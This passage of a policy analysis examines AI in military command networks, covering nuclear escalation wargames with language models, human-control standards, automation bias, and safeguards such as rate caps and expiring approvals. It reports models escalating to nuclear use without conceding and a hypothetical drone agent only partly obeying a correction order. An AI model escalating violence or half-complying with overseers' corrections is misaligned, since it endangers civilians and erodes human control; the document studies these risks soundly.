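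American plans could increase the overlap. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's joint command strategy. This does not mean giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into those systems. But Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, considers the use of AI in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. A president could therefore receive an assessment without knowing that AI had influenced it.

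### RAND's wargame with automated forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore automated escalation. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and Japan had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, has described the moves.

China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China launched a large missile attack on their fleets.

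RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but judging by the sequence of moves, misunderstanding seems at least as important. The Americans could not tell what the lone destroyer was meant to achieve, and the Chinese side may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft carried little risk. Uncertainty about the rules could make such mistakes more likely. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, considers the current rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air inadequate or ambiguous for uncrewed craft.

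RAND also suggested that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger than when machines decide and people are at risk. The first case fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In the wargame, however, the side that relied more on human decisions lost the initiative, which would tempt a real force to automate more.

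The wargame can show ways a crisis could go wrong, but not how likely they are. Different players might have ignored the destroyer. Neither China nor the United States had large automated forces of this kind in 2020, so the game relied on assumptions about how such forces would behave.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since had language models play the leaders. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, all five models tested escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now several generations old.

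In a more recent experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models react to each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time. Each model appeared 14 times, including games against itself. The table shows how many times each model reached each level in those appearances.

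| | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minor one to surrender, though some reduced their violence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to isolate.

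The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice when an accident escalated an extreme nuclear move it had chosen. A small fault in an automated network is likewise more dangerous when both sides have already escalated close to all-out war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

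These results are less reassuring than they look because a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, the chance of at least one use in 16 turns would be about 28 per cent. The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 24 per cent. Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions and had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show how models respond to an opponent or whether people would do better.

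The design of a game may explain much of the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which the models wrote their own moves and set their own goals. The two sides avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran each version only a few times and do not know whether the goals or the freedom to write moves made the difference. But military planners usually give their software an objective, so the models' restraint without an assigned objective offers limited reassurance.

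None of these simulations connected a model to a real command network, and armed forces say people will make the decisions. The findings therefore matter more for models that draft options than for models that make decisions. If a planning tool's options never include a concession, a commander choosing among them may not consider one, and the opponent's tool may omit concessions too.

### Promises to keep people in charge

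In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan welcomes the statement but notes that it is not binding. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some promise of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea.

The promises differ in how much they cover. In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. That could include intelligence and warning, though the paper does not mention AI. An early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI had similar language, but the final version dropped all references to nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's statement concerns the decision itself, so a government could keep that promise while software selected the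 evidence and wrote the options.

Keeping a person in charge also does not remove every automatic step. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. According to people who worked on it, once activated, Perimeter would check for nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, then give a bunker crew the power to launch. The crew would make the final decision, but the system would transfer that authority to them automatically, partly on the basis of a broken communications link.

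### The case that networks give leaders more time

Better networks could also make war less likely. Shanahan acknowledges that AI could improve early warning, track forces more consistently and help verify arms control agreements. A leader who can check an alarm against several independent sensors has less reason to act on the first report. Faster analysis could help too. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, cutting the time analysts need to assess the launch from ten minutes to four gives the leader six more minutes to decide.

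In the Cuban missile crisis, early information gave President Kennedy time to deliberate. American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October 1962, before most were ready to fire. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and debated with his advisers in secret until he announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Several advisers had first favoured air strikes. If the United States had discovered the missiles only when they were ready to fire, Kennedy might have had much less time to decide.

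A network that gathers information faster may shorten the time people allow themselves to make decisions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the absence of war between the great powers during the Cold War partly to direct communication and to decision times measured in hours, which AI could shorten. Better tracking can also frighten an opponent. If a country thinks a rival can find all of its missile submarines, it may fear losing them and be tempted to strike first.

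Faster warning therefore helps most when leaders use the saved time to check and deliberate. If they use the six minutes saved on analysis to decide sooner, they have no more time to think than before. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept authority.

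## Whether people can control a joined command network

American officials have promised that in Maven, Agent Network and nuclear command, AI will speed up the work and people will keep the authority to decide. But a commander with that authority can still lack the facts or the time to use it well. In a joined network, software that other offices run also shapes most of what the commander knows.

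### In, on and out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" if a machine can't act until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but the person can watch and stop it. If the machine acts and nobody can step in, people are "out of the loop". A warship's defensive gun can work in any of these ways. Its crew may approve each burst or stand ready to stop the gun as it fires by itself, but some missiles arrive too fast for anyone to do either.

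Each label describes one decision, but a network makes thousands of decisions before anyone sees a target. Suppose satellites photograph 10,000 vehicles in a day. A recognition model marks 500 of them as possible missile launchers, and a ranking tool shows the top 40 to a commander to approve or reject. The commander is in the loop for those 40 vehicles. Software alone dismisses the other 9,960, so if the model misses a launcher, nobody has a chance to correct the error.

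The commander also judges the 40 by labels, positions and scores that software supplied. If five programs handle each record in turn, and each independently gets 98 per cent of records right, nearly one record in ten contains an error by the time it reaches the commander. An official can truthfully say that a person approves every strike, even though software chose which strikes that person considered. Staff officers have always filtered what commanders see, but a commander can ask an officer what he left out and why.

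### Four conditions for meaningful control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats have argued about its meaning ever since. The phrase becomes testable if it means that a person must have the information, time, authority and ability to change the outcome.

Reviewers must have information that could show a recommendation to be wrong, preferably from a source the software did not use. Testers can check this by planting false recommendations and seeing whether reviewers have enough information to detect them. Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes had full authority to hold fire, but his crew told him the aircraft was descending, based on data from a different aircraft.

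Testers can check whether reviewers have enough time by measuring how long trained reviewers need to catch the planted errors without a deadline, then comparing that with the time they get in operations. Reviewers have authority if they may refuse to approve a target without anyone else's consent. A formal right to refuse means little if superiors judge officers by how many targets they approve, so an exercise should include some refusals and record how superiors respond.

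Finally, a refusal must reach the machines and change what they do. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the change that follows an order by the change the commander intended. In the paper's invented scenario, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target, for a ratio of 0.4. An agent that makes its own plans can fit a correction into its existing plan in this way, which a conventional drone following fixed waypoints cannot do.

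Sahoo treats control as a matter of degree and scores it by its weakest element. The same rule suits the four conditions. A reviewer who scores 0.9 for information, authority and ability but 0.1 for time has a fairly high average of 0.7, but too little time to control much.

Control also requires that the person with the facts can reach the person who can stop an attack. Over Iraq in 1994, an officer aboard the radar plane could have stopped the attack on the Black Hawks, but the pilots never reported to that officer. Joining systems can put these people in touch, but it can also separate them. For example, an analyst who doubts a detection may work in one command, while the officer who approves the strike works in another and sees only a score.

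### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on human control of autonomous weapons is Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement, as DoD summarises it, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person in the loop. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

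According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, operators must also have adequate training, and the controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Both requirements help operators understand the information they receive, but neither guarantees a minimum time for review.

The directive's scope is a bigger problem for networks. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns weapons can meet this definition and should count as a weapon system, though readers usually apply the definition to drones or missiles. CSIS wants more military autonomy, so it is not making this argument to get autonomous weapons banned.

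CSIS's proposal also has a gap. Its formal definition still covers only software that selects and engages targets without a person. That would exclude Agent Network, because the department says commanders make every decision. CSIS then adds that its proposal would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Agent Network and probably much of Maven. This broader version fits the risk better because it includes tools that only make recommendations. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the definitions.

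On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who helped write the earlier policy, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. The memorandum's effect on safeguards will depend on the directive's new wording.

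The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition covers the information and ability people need to control a system, but not the time or authority. It also works better for mistakes that can be reversed, since a commander who monitors outcomes can redirect a drone that is watching the wrong road but cannot undo a strike.

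AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records a provision Congress enacted on giving notice of waivers under the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft for the following year went further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

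### The argument that control is infeasible

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a September hearing in Washington where critics raised that fear. A stronger version holds that no approval procedure can give people control of a fast network. It needs three premises:

1. A joined network produces decisions faster than people can check them.
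2. A person who cannot check a decision does not control it.
3. Competition with an enemy prevents a force from slowing down or adding enough reviewers.

The first premise conflates having too many decisions with having too little time for each. More staff can solve the first problem. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 342 a day. If an analyst spent an hour reviewing each target, the reviews would fill about 43 eight-hour shifts a day. US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, which would need 125 shifts.

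| | Targets | Shifts needed at one hour each | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average day | 342 | 43 | 28 minutes |
| First day | 1,000 | 125 | 10 minutes |

The last column uses the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell and assumes that each member spends one full shift reviewing targets. A cell of 2,000, like the one in the 2003 Iraq war, could have spent more than 46 hours of staff time on each target on an average day. An hour may be too little for a hard case, but even if every target needed two analysts for four hours each, the work would fill 342 shifts a day.

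The United States can assign large numbers of people to a task it considers important. When Iran shot down an F-15E in April, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. Targeting analysts take a long time to train, but a shortage of them results from earlier staffing choices, and the number of targets per day is also partly a choice.

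These figures do not include the number of targets that AI proposed, the number that planners had reviewed before the war, or the time that any review took. If software proposed three targets for each one that US forces struck, analysts would need about 128 shifts to check an average day's proposals. But planners may have finished much of the first day's work months earlier.

Adding staff helps less when the problem is a deadline. Suppose a mobile launcher will drive away 15 minutes after a drone detects it, and sending the order and flying the missile take 11 minutes. That leaves four minutes for review, and a hundred extra analysts can't finish an hour's work in that time unless it can be divided neatly among them. Buildings don't move, so a force can't use this excuse for fixed targets such as the school in Minab. The first premise is therefore true of incoming missiles and some moving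 targets. For planned strikes, it is true only if the force has chosen to have too few reviewers or to strike at too fast a pace.

The second premise is mostly right about individual strikes, but people can control a process without checking everything it produces. If analysts thoroughly checked a random tenth of the 342 daily targets, and one target in ten was wrong, they would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one error on the first day and could then stop the system. Stopping it would not help people already harmed by strikes on unchecked targets, so sampling is better suited to decisions about where to send fuel than to decisions about whom to bomb.

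The third premise holds for a ship under missile attack, where the enemy does set the tempo. In the Iran campaign, however, the United States largely chose how many targets to strike each day. Halving the rate would have stretched 38 days of strikes to 76, and missiles from surviving launchers might have killed people in the extra time. Those possible deaths are a serious reason not to slow the strikes, but they do not make control impossible.

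Evidence from drones better supports the premise. CSIS estimates that one strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. At that ratio, operating 1,000 drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. Few forces could spare that many, and one that tried could lose to an enemy whose drones needed fewer people.

### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Even a fully staffed review can fail if reviewers trust the software too much. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft using gauges, and gave some of them a computer aid that warned of problems. The researchers told these students that the gauges were fully reliable but the aid was not. The students still missed about 41 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted,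 students with the aid followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

Adding a second person does not easily remove this automation bias. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka's team found that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone. Two officers who approve a target from the same screen may therefore provide little more protection than one.

An automated system's reliability and a person's workload both affect how well that person catches the system's failures. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulator while an automated system watched the engines. They caught about 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This is a reason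 to give reviewers no other tasks, which will be difficult for a headquarters that is cutting its staff.

People also lose track of what is happening when a machine does the work. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system for a navigation task and then made it fail. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure and understood the situation less well, although they had seen the same information as the others. A reviewer who has to take over from the network in the middle of a fight would probably have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

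In a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and usually reduced workload, but made people worse at coping with failures. This harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Maven and Agent Network go beyond analysis when they recommend what to strike as well as show what sensors have found.

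All these experiments used small groups and simple tasks. In 2024 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some officers worse reviewers. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence about how knowledge affects trust than about how often a trained crew would make mistakes.

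### Supervising agents

AI agents make supervision harder because they take many steps and change their plans. A review of supervision research by Richard and colleagues cites 2026 studies of software and web agents in which users checked selectively and relied on rules of thumb because they could not inspect everything. In a 2025 experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, 248 people used language-model agents for tasks such as booking flights. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and people helped carry it out, but people also trusted bad plans that looked plausible.

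Experience seems to change how people supervise. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), rather than simply paying less attention. However, programmers can usually undo a bad change, so this way of working is much safer for them than for a targeting staff.

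A formula from robotics gives a rough limit on how many agents one person can supervise. It divides the time an agent can safely run without attention by the time each check takes, then adds one. If an agent can run for nine minutes and a check takes one minute, a person can supervise ten. If the supervisor needs another minute to remember what that agent was doing, the limit falls to five. It falls further in battle, when agents need attention more often and several may need it at once.

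Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning tasks as units move and lose equipment. How many items each officer must watch depends on how fast the system produces them rather than on the number of officers. Officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is heaviest. Clearer displays can help, but the review finds that explanations sometimes increase misplaced trust by making a recommendation sound more plausible. In studies of people supervising vehicles remotely, the time available was among the best predictors of whether they could take over, and it often mattered more than experience.

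### The reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

The best-known allegation that human review was only a formality concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that rated Gaza's residents. In *+972*'s 2024 report, one intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day, adding nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. They also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

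If the officers are right, the review lacked information as well as time. Suppose Lavender named 100 people and ten were not militants. Checking that each was male would remove any women, but a policeman, a militant's male relative or a man with a militant's name would still pass. More time would have helped only if the officers also had to look at the intelligence behind each rating.

The reported pace also suggests that spending only 20 seconds on each target was a choice rather than a necessity. An officer who approved 60 targets a day at that speed spent 20 minutes on them. In an eight-hour shift, he could have spent eight minutes on each, although he probably had other duties.

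The Israeli military, which denies having a system that identifies militants, said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check the approval records. The two accounts are partly compatible, because officers can skip checks that an army requires. Records of what analysts opened, and for how long, would help establish whether officers skipped these checks.

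### What an approval rate can and cannot show

If reviewers approve 99 per cent of a system's recommendations, critics may conclude that the reviewers are not really checking them, while the system's makers may conclude that the system is excellent. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell who is right, because it depends on three unknowns: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the share of those errors that reviewers catch (*d*), and the share of correct recommendations that they reject (*f*).

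approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Very different values give the same answer. Out of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong | Errors caught | Correct ones rejected | Approved | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful review | 10 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| Fair system, half-attentive review | 20 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 10 |
| Poor system, empty review | 100 | 1 | 9 | 990 | 99 |

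A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret because, as Richard and colleagues point out, approvals increase both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. Greater reliability can also create the habit, as in the engine-monitoring experiment. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of its requests for permission. On its own, that figure could reflect reliability, habit or both.

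Planting false recommendations among the real ones can show whether reviewers catch a system's errors. If reviewers miss all of 30 planted errors, they probably catch fewer than 10 per cent of such errors, whatever their approval rate. The planted errors must resemble the system's real mistakes, and reviewers must not know when they are being tested. Recording why reviewers reject a target also helps, because a careful reviewer can usually name the deciding fact. For nearly all military systems, neither the approval rate nor the catch rate is public.

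### Whether control can move upward

Defenders of automation reply that people don't need to approve each action if they control the rules. A commander can decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that much human control already works this way. A pilot bombing through cloud may never see the planned target, and relies on the people who chose it and set the limits on the strike.

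*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A commander who no longer decides which drone watches which road may still get every road watched. The commander may even have more control than before if approving each drone's movements had left no time to think about the battle.

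Control of a joined command network requires a working link between its levels. According to Chin and colleagues, whoever is in control must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do about it and intervene, and the goals of the lower parts must match those of the whole. A commander who sets limits must therefore be able to tell whether the network is keeping to them.

The main objection is that rules give control only if someone can foresee what they will produce. If a weapon is ordered to attack military radars that transmit from a stretch of open sea during the next two hours, a staff can work out roughly what it might hit. The results of an order to disrupt the enemy's supplies while keeping civilian harm low are harder to predict, because an AI agent has to decide what counts as a supply, how to weigh a bridge against a warehouse, and when civilian harm is low enough. Sahoo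 warns that an enemy could influence those decisions with planted intelligence, so that a genuine order leads to an attack the person who gave it never intended.

Joining systems makes the effects of even a precise rule less predictable, because other offices control its inputs. Suppose a commander lets missile batteries fire at any aircraft that software rates at least 95 per cent likely to be hostile. In trials, about 12 aircraft a day meet that threshold. Another office then updates the identification model, which now gives higher ratings, and 40 aircraft a day meet it. The batteries may now fire at more than three times as many aircraft, although the rule has not changed and nobody had to ask the commander for consent.

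An exercise can test whether setting a network's rules gives a commander control over what it attacks. Before the exercise, the commander's staff write down what kinds of target the rules will allow the network to attack, roughly how many, and what it will leave alone. Umpires then compare this forecast with what happens, including after the network is updated or the opposing side deceives it. A ship's crew could probably pass this test for a defensive gun that fires only within a fixed sector and at targets above a minimum speed. No armed force has published such a result for a network of agents that replan as they go. Without one, a commander who gives such a network broad goals cannot claim that setting its rules amounted to choosing its targets.

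## Ways to limit the damage and what they cost

A commander who cannot foresee everything a network will do can still limit how far its mistakes spread and how quickly the network acts on them. Most ways of doing this mean giving up speed, information or staff time, so a force has to decide which losses it can accept.

### Splitting the network into cells

A network designer can group units into cells that share everything internally but little with other cells, much as shipbuilders divide hulls into watertight compartments so that one hole does not sink the ship. This limits how far cascades and false tracks spread, since both travel along links.

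Suppose 60 air defence units share every track, so a false track misleads all 60. A designer splits them into six cells of ten, each with a gateway that checks outgoing tracks and stops 80 per cent of the false ones. A false track then misleads only the ten units in its own cell 80 per cent of the time and all 60 the rest of the time, for an average of 20 units.

The effect of a check depends on where it takes place. Suppose the other five cells each compare incoming tracks with their own sensors instead, and each stops 80 per cent of the false ones. The average is still 20 units, but a false track now misleads everyone only if all five checks fail. If the checks are independent, the chance of this is about one in 3,000 instead of one in five. If all the cells run the same checking software, the checks will tend to fail together, and much of this benefit disappears.

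Dividing the network into cells also loses information. Suppose a cruise missile flies along the boundary between two cells, within range of two radars from each. Each radar has a 40 per cent chance of detecting it in any given minute, and the software opens a track only when two radars detect it in the same minute. If all four radars share their detections, the chance of opening a track is 52 per cent a minute. If they share detections only within their own cell, both radars in one cell must detect the missile, and the chance falls to 29 per cent. The average wait for a track rises from 1.9 minutes to 3.4, and in the extra time a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour travels 22 kilometres. Radars near a boundary could report to both cells, but false detections would then cross the boundary too.

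The best evidence for dividing networks comes from civilian ones. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the shipping company Maersk within minutes and disabled tens of thousands of its computers. Technicians rebuilt the network using one surviving copy of the records that controlled access to it. That copy was in Ghana and survived because a power cut had, by chance, disconnected it before the malware arrived.

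### Fighting on when cut off

Units also need a way to work when their links fail altogether. *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the U.S. Army replicated its Southwest Asia network and command services in Europe, so that staff there could take over if Iran hit the Army's main data centre or satellite hub in the Middle East. Early in the war, Iranian attacks struck two satellite terminals at a U.S. naval base in Bahrain. A spokesperson would not say whether the Army used the backup, so the case shows that a force can prepare one but not how well it works under attack.

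This kind of backup protects against missiles but much less against a faulty update, which could reach both copies. It also takes up capacity elsewhere, and the general in charge said her greatest concern was taking network services away from one region to supply another.

The Army had nearly 70 separate networks to unify, and technicians had to reproduce the Middle East network's design in Europe. A common design would make the next transfer easier, but it would also remove differences that might have stopped a fault from spreading. Many of the old divisions followed geography and blocked useful data as readily as errors. Designers of the unified network could put divisions where they are more useful, but they have to plan them.

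A crew that cannot reach a backup in Europe needs its own sensors, standing orders and practice at working alone, along with a local copy of the information that prevents the worst mistakes, such as a list of protected sites. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and that equipment failures then stopped them from receiving electronic messages. Headquarters had the list, but staff there did not notice that the target's coordinates matched the hospital's. A copy on the aircraft would have given the crew a chance to notice the match themselves.

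Fallback modes require time for training and money for equipment that looks redundant until the network fails. Crews also fight less effectively in these modes. For example, F-15 pilots without Link 16 had a much lower kill ratio in trials in the 1990s.

### A second model and a record of sources

A force can use one model to propose targets and another to check them, but the checker will miss any mistakes that both models make. Suppose the first model proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A checker that catches 90 per cent of errors would leave five wrong targets. If the two models share 30 of the 50 mistakes, the checker will miss all 30 and perhaps two of the other 20, leaving 32.

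Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. A buyer should therefore test both models on the same hard cases before relying on one to check the other, or give the checker different evidence, such as radar data when the first model used photographs. The checker will also reject some correct proposals. If it rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones, staff will have about 48 extra disputes to settle, and a mobile target may leave before they finish.

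Records of where each piece of data came from guard against double counting and make repairs possible. In the framework Sahoo proposes, people who discover a false source can flag it to every agent that used it, reset the affected conclusions to a neutral starting point, and have the agents rebuild them from approved sources. Without such records, they might have to erase everything the agents have learned.

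Because source records can endanger informants, an intelligence agency could replace each informant's name with a code that stays the same across reports. Recipients' software could then match reports from the same person without identifying that person. An enemy who stole enough of these reports might still work out who the informant was, so agencies would probably omit the codes for their most sensitive sources, and some reports from the same person would still be counted as coming from separate sources.

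### Limits that halt action automatically

A limit on rate or area stops a network that is acting too often or in the wrong place, even if nobody knows why. It addresses runaway loops and sudden changes in behaviour. The five-second trading pause that helped end the flash crash worked this way. If a software update let missile batteries fire at 40 aircraft a day instead of 12, a cap of 20 would halt automatic firing partway through the first day and prompt someone to ask what had changed.

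Sahoo extends the idea to AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 according to how hard it is to undo, and an agent whose scores add up to its allowance must pause until a person authorises more. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones have an allowance of 5 each, but only 25 between them. If all eight are equally active, the shared limit stops them after about 3 points each. The shared limit catches combined harm that no single drone's score would reveal. The drones must also check in every 15 minutes, and one that misses a check-in may take only reversible actions until it re-establishes contact.

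An enemy can exploit such limits. In the scenario, false sensor data misleads some of the eight drones, and the rules restrict all of them to reversible actions for about five minutes. This does little harm when the drones are only watching a river crossing, but an enemy who could halt a city's air defences for five minutes would gain a great deal. Jamming the check-ins could have the same effect. If a battery has a cap on its shots, an enemy could use them up with cheap drones before sending missiles.

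These problems are a reason to set limits according to what the action does. For instance, a ship could have no cap on shooting down missiles within a fixed sector but a strict cap on strikes against the launchers. A limit does not prevent the first mistake, and the right number is difficult to choose. Crews will get used to overriding a limit that is too low, and one that is too high will take effect only after great damage. Sahoo uses a scenario to explain how the rules would fit together, but nobody has tested them on a real force.

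### Approvals that expire

An AI agent can change without an announced update as it stores memories and gains tools. Richard and colleagues therefore propose attaching expiry conditions to approvals and having named people take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

An AI agent's approval could expire after 30 days, or earlier if the agent gained access to a new database, started delegating work to another agent or drifted from its tested behaviour. Similarly, American pilots already may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, however well they did in their original test.

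Richard and colleagues explain the reasoning through an "assurance case", which has three parts: a claim about what the system will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. They find that the argument is the weak part for agents, because the agent in service may no longer resemble the one tested. This makes it hard to defend a broad claim that an agent is safe for command work. A narrower claim may be defensible if the test methods mature, for example that an agent limited to four databases and unable to send orders gives similar answers on repeated runs.

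If a full test takes three days, testers could examine a copy while the original keeps working, but the original would have three more days of memories when they finished. They could also restore the tested version every night, so the test results would still apply, but this would erase whatever the agent had learned about the enemy that day. Many commanders will want to keep the memories, and in a war they will press for waivers, so someone outside their chain of command should decide whether an approval has lapsed.

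Someone also needs to be responsible for the connections between systems. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), a paper on AI in decisions to go to war, argues that people usually blame developers or users after a failure and overlook the integrators who fitted the system into the organisation. It also calls for emergency plans for shutting a system down without causing failures elsewhere. An approval could require such a plan and expire if the integrator's post fell vacant.

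### Orders that state a purpose

Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. The Prussian army developed an early form in the 19th century, and American and other NATO forces now teach it. It helps when links are lost, because a unit that knows the purpose of an operation can adapt without new orders. It also means that fewer decisions reach the top. Van Riper's forces in Millennium Challenge worked this way when they attacked with little radio traffic.

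Delegation weakens coordination. Two units that know the same purpose may still attack the same target or leave a gap between them. Delegation also needs firm exceptions, as the Black Hawk shootdown showed. A commander might leave units free to choose their routes and timing but require a second opinion before anyone fires on an unidentified aircraft in clear weather.

Officers learn to interpret a commander's purpose through years of shared training that AI agents lack, which is a reason not to give agents the same freedom. In a test Sahoo proposes for agents, operators write typical orders and record what each one means, a team playing the enemy plants misleading information, and testers measure how far the agent's interpretation departs from the recorded one. The gap between two meanings is hard to score. Testers can easily tell that an agent watched the wrong bridge, but they may disagree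 about whether "delay the enemy" allowed it to block a road that civilians were using to escape.

### Testers, incident reports and civilian-harm teams

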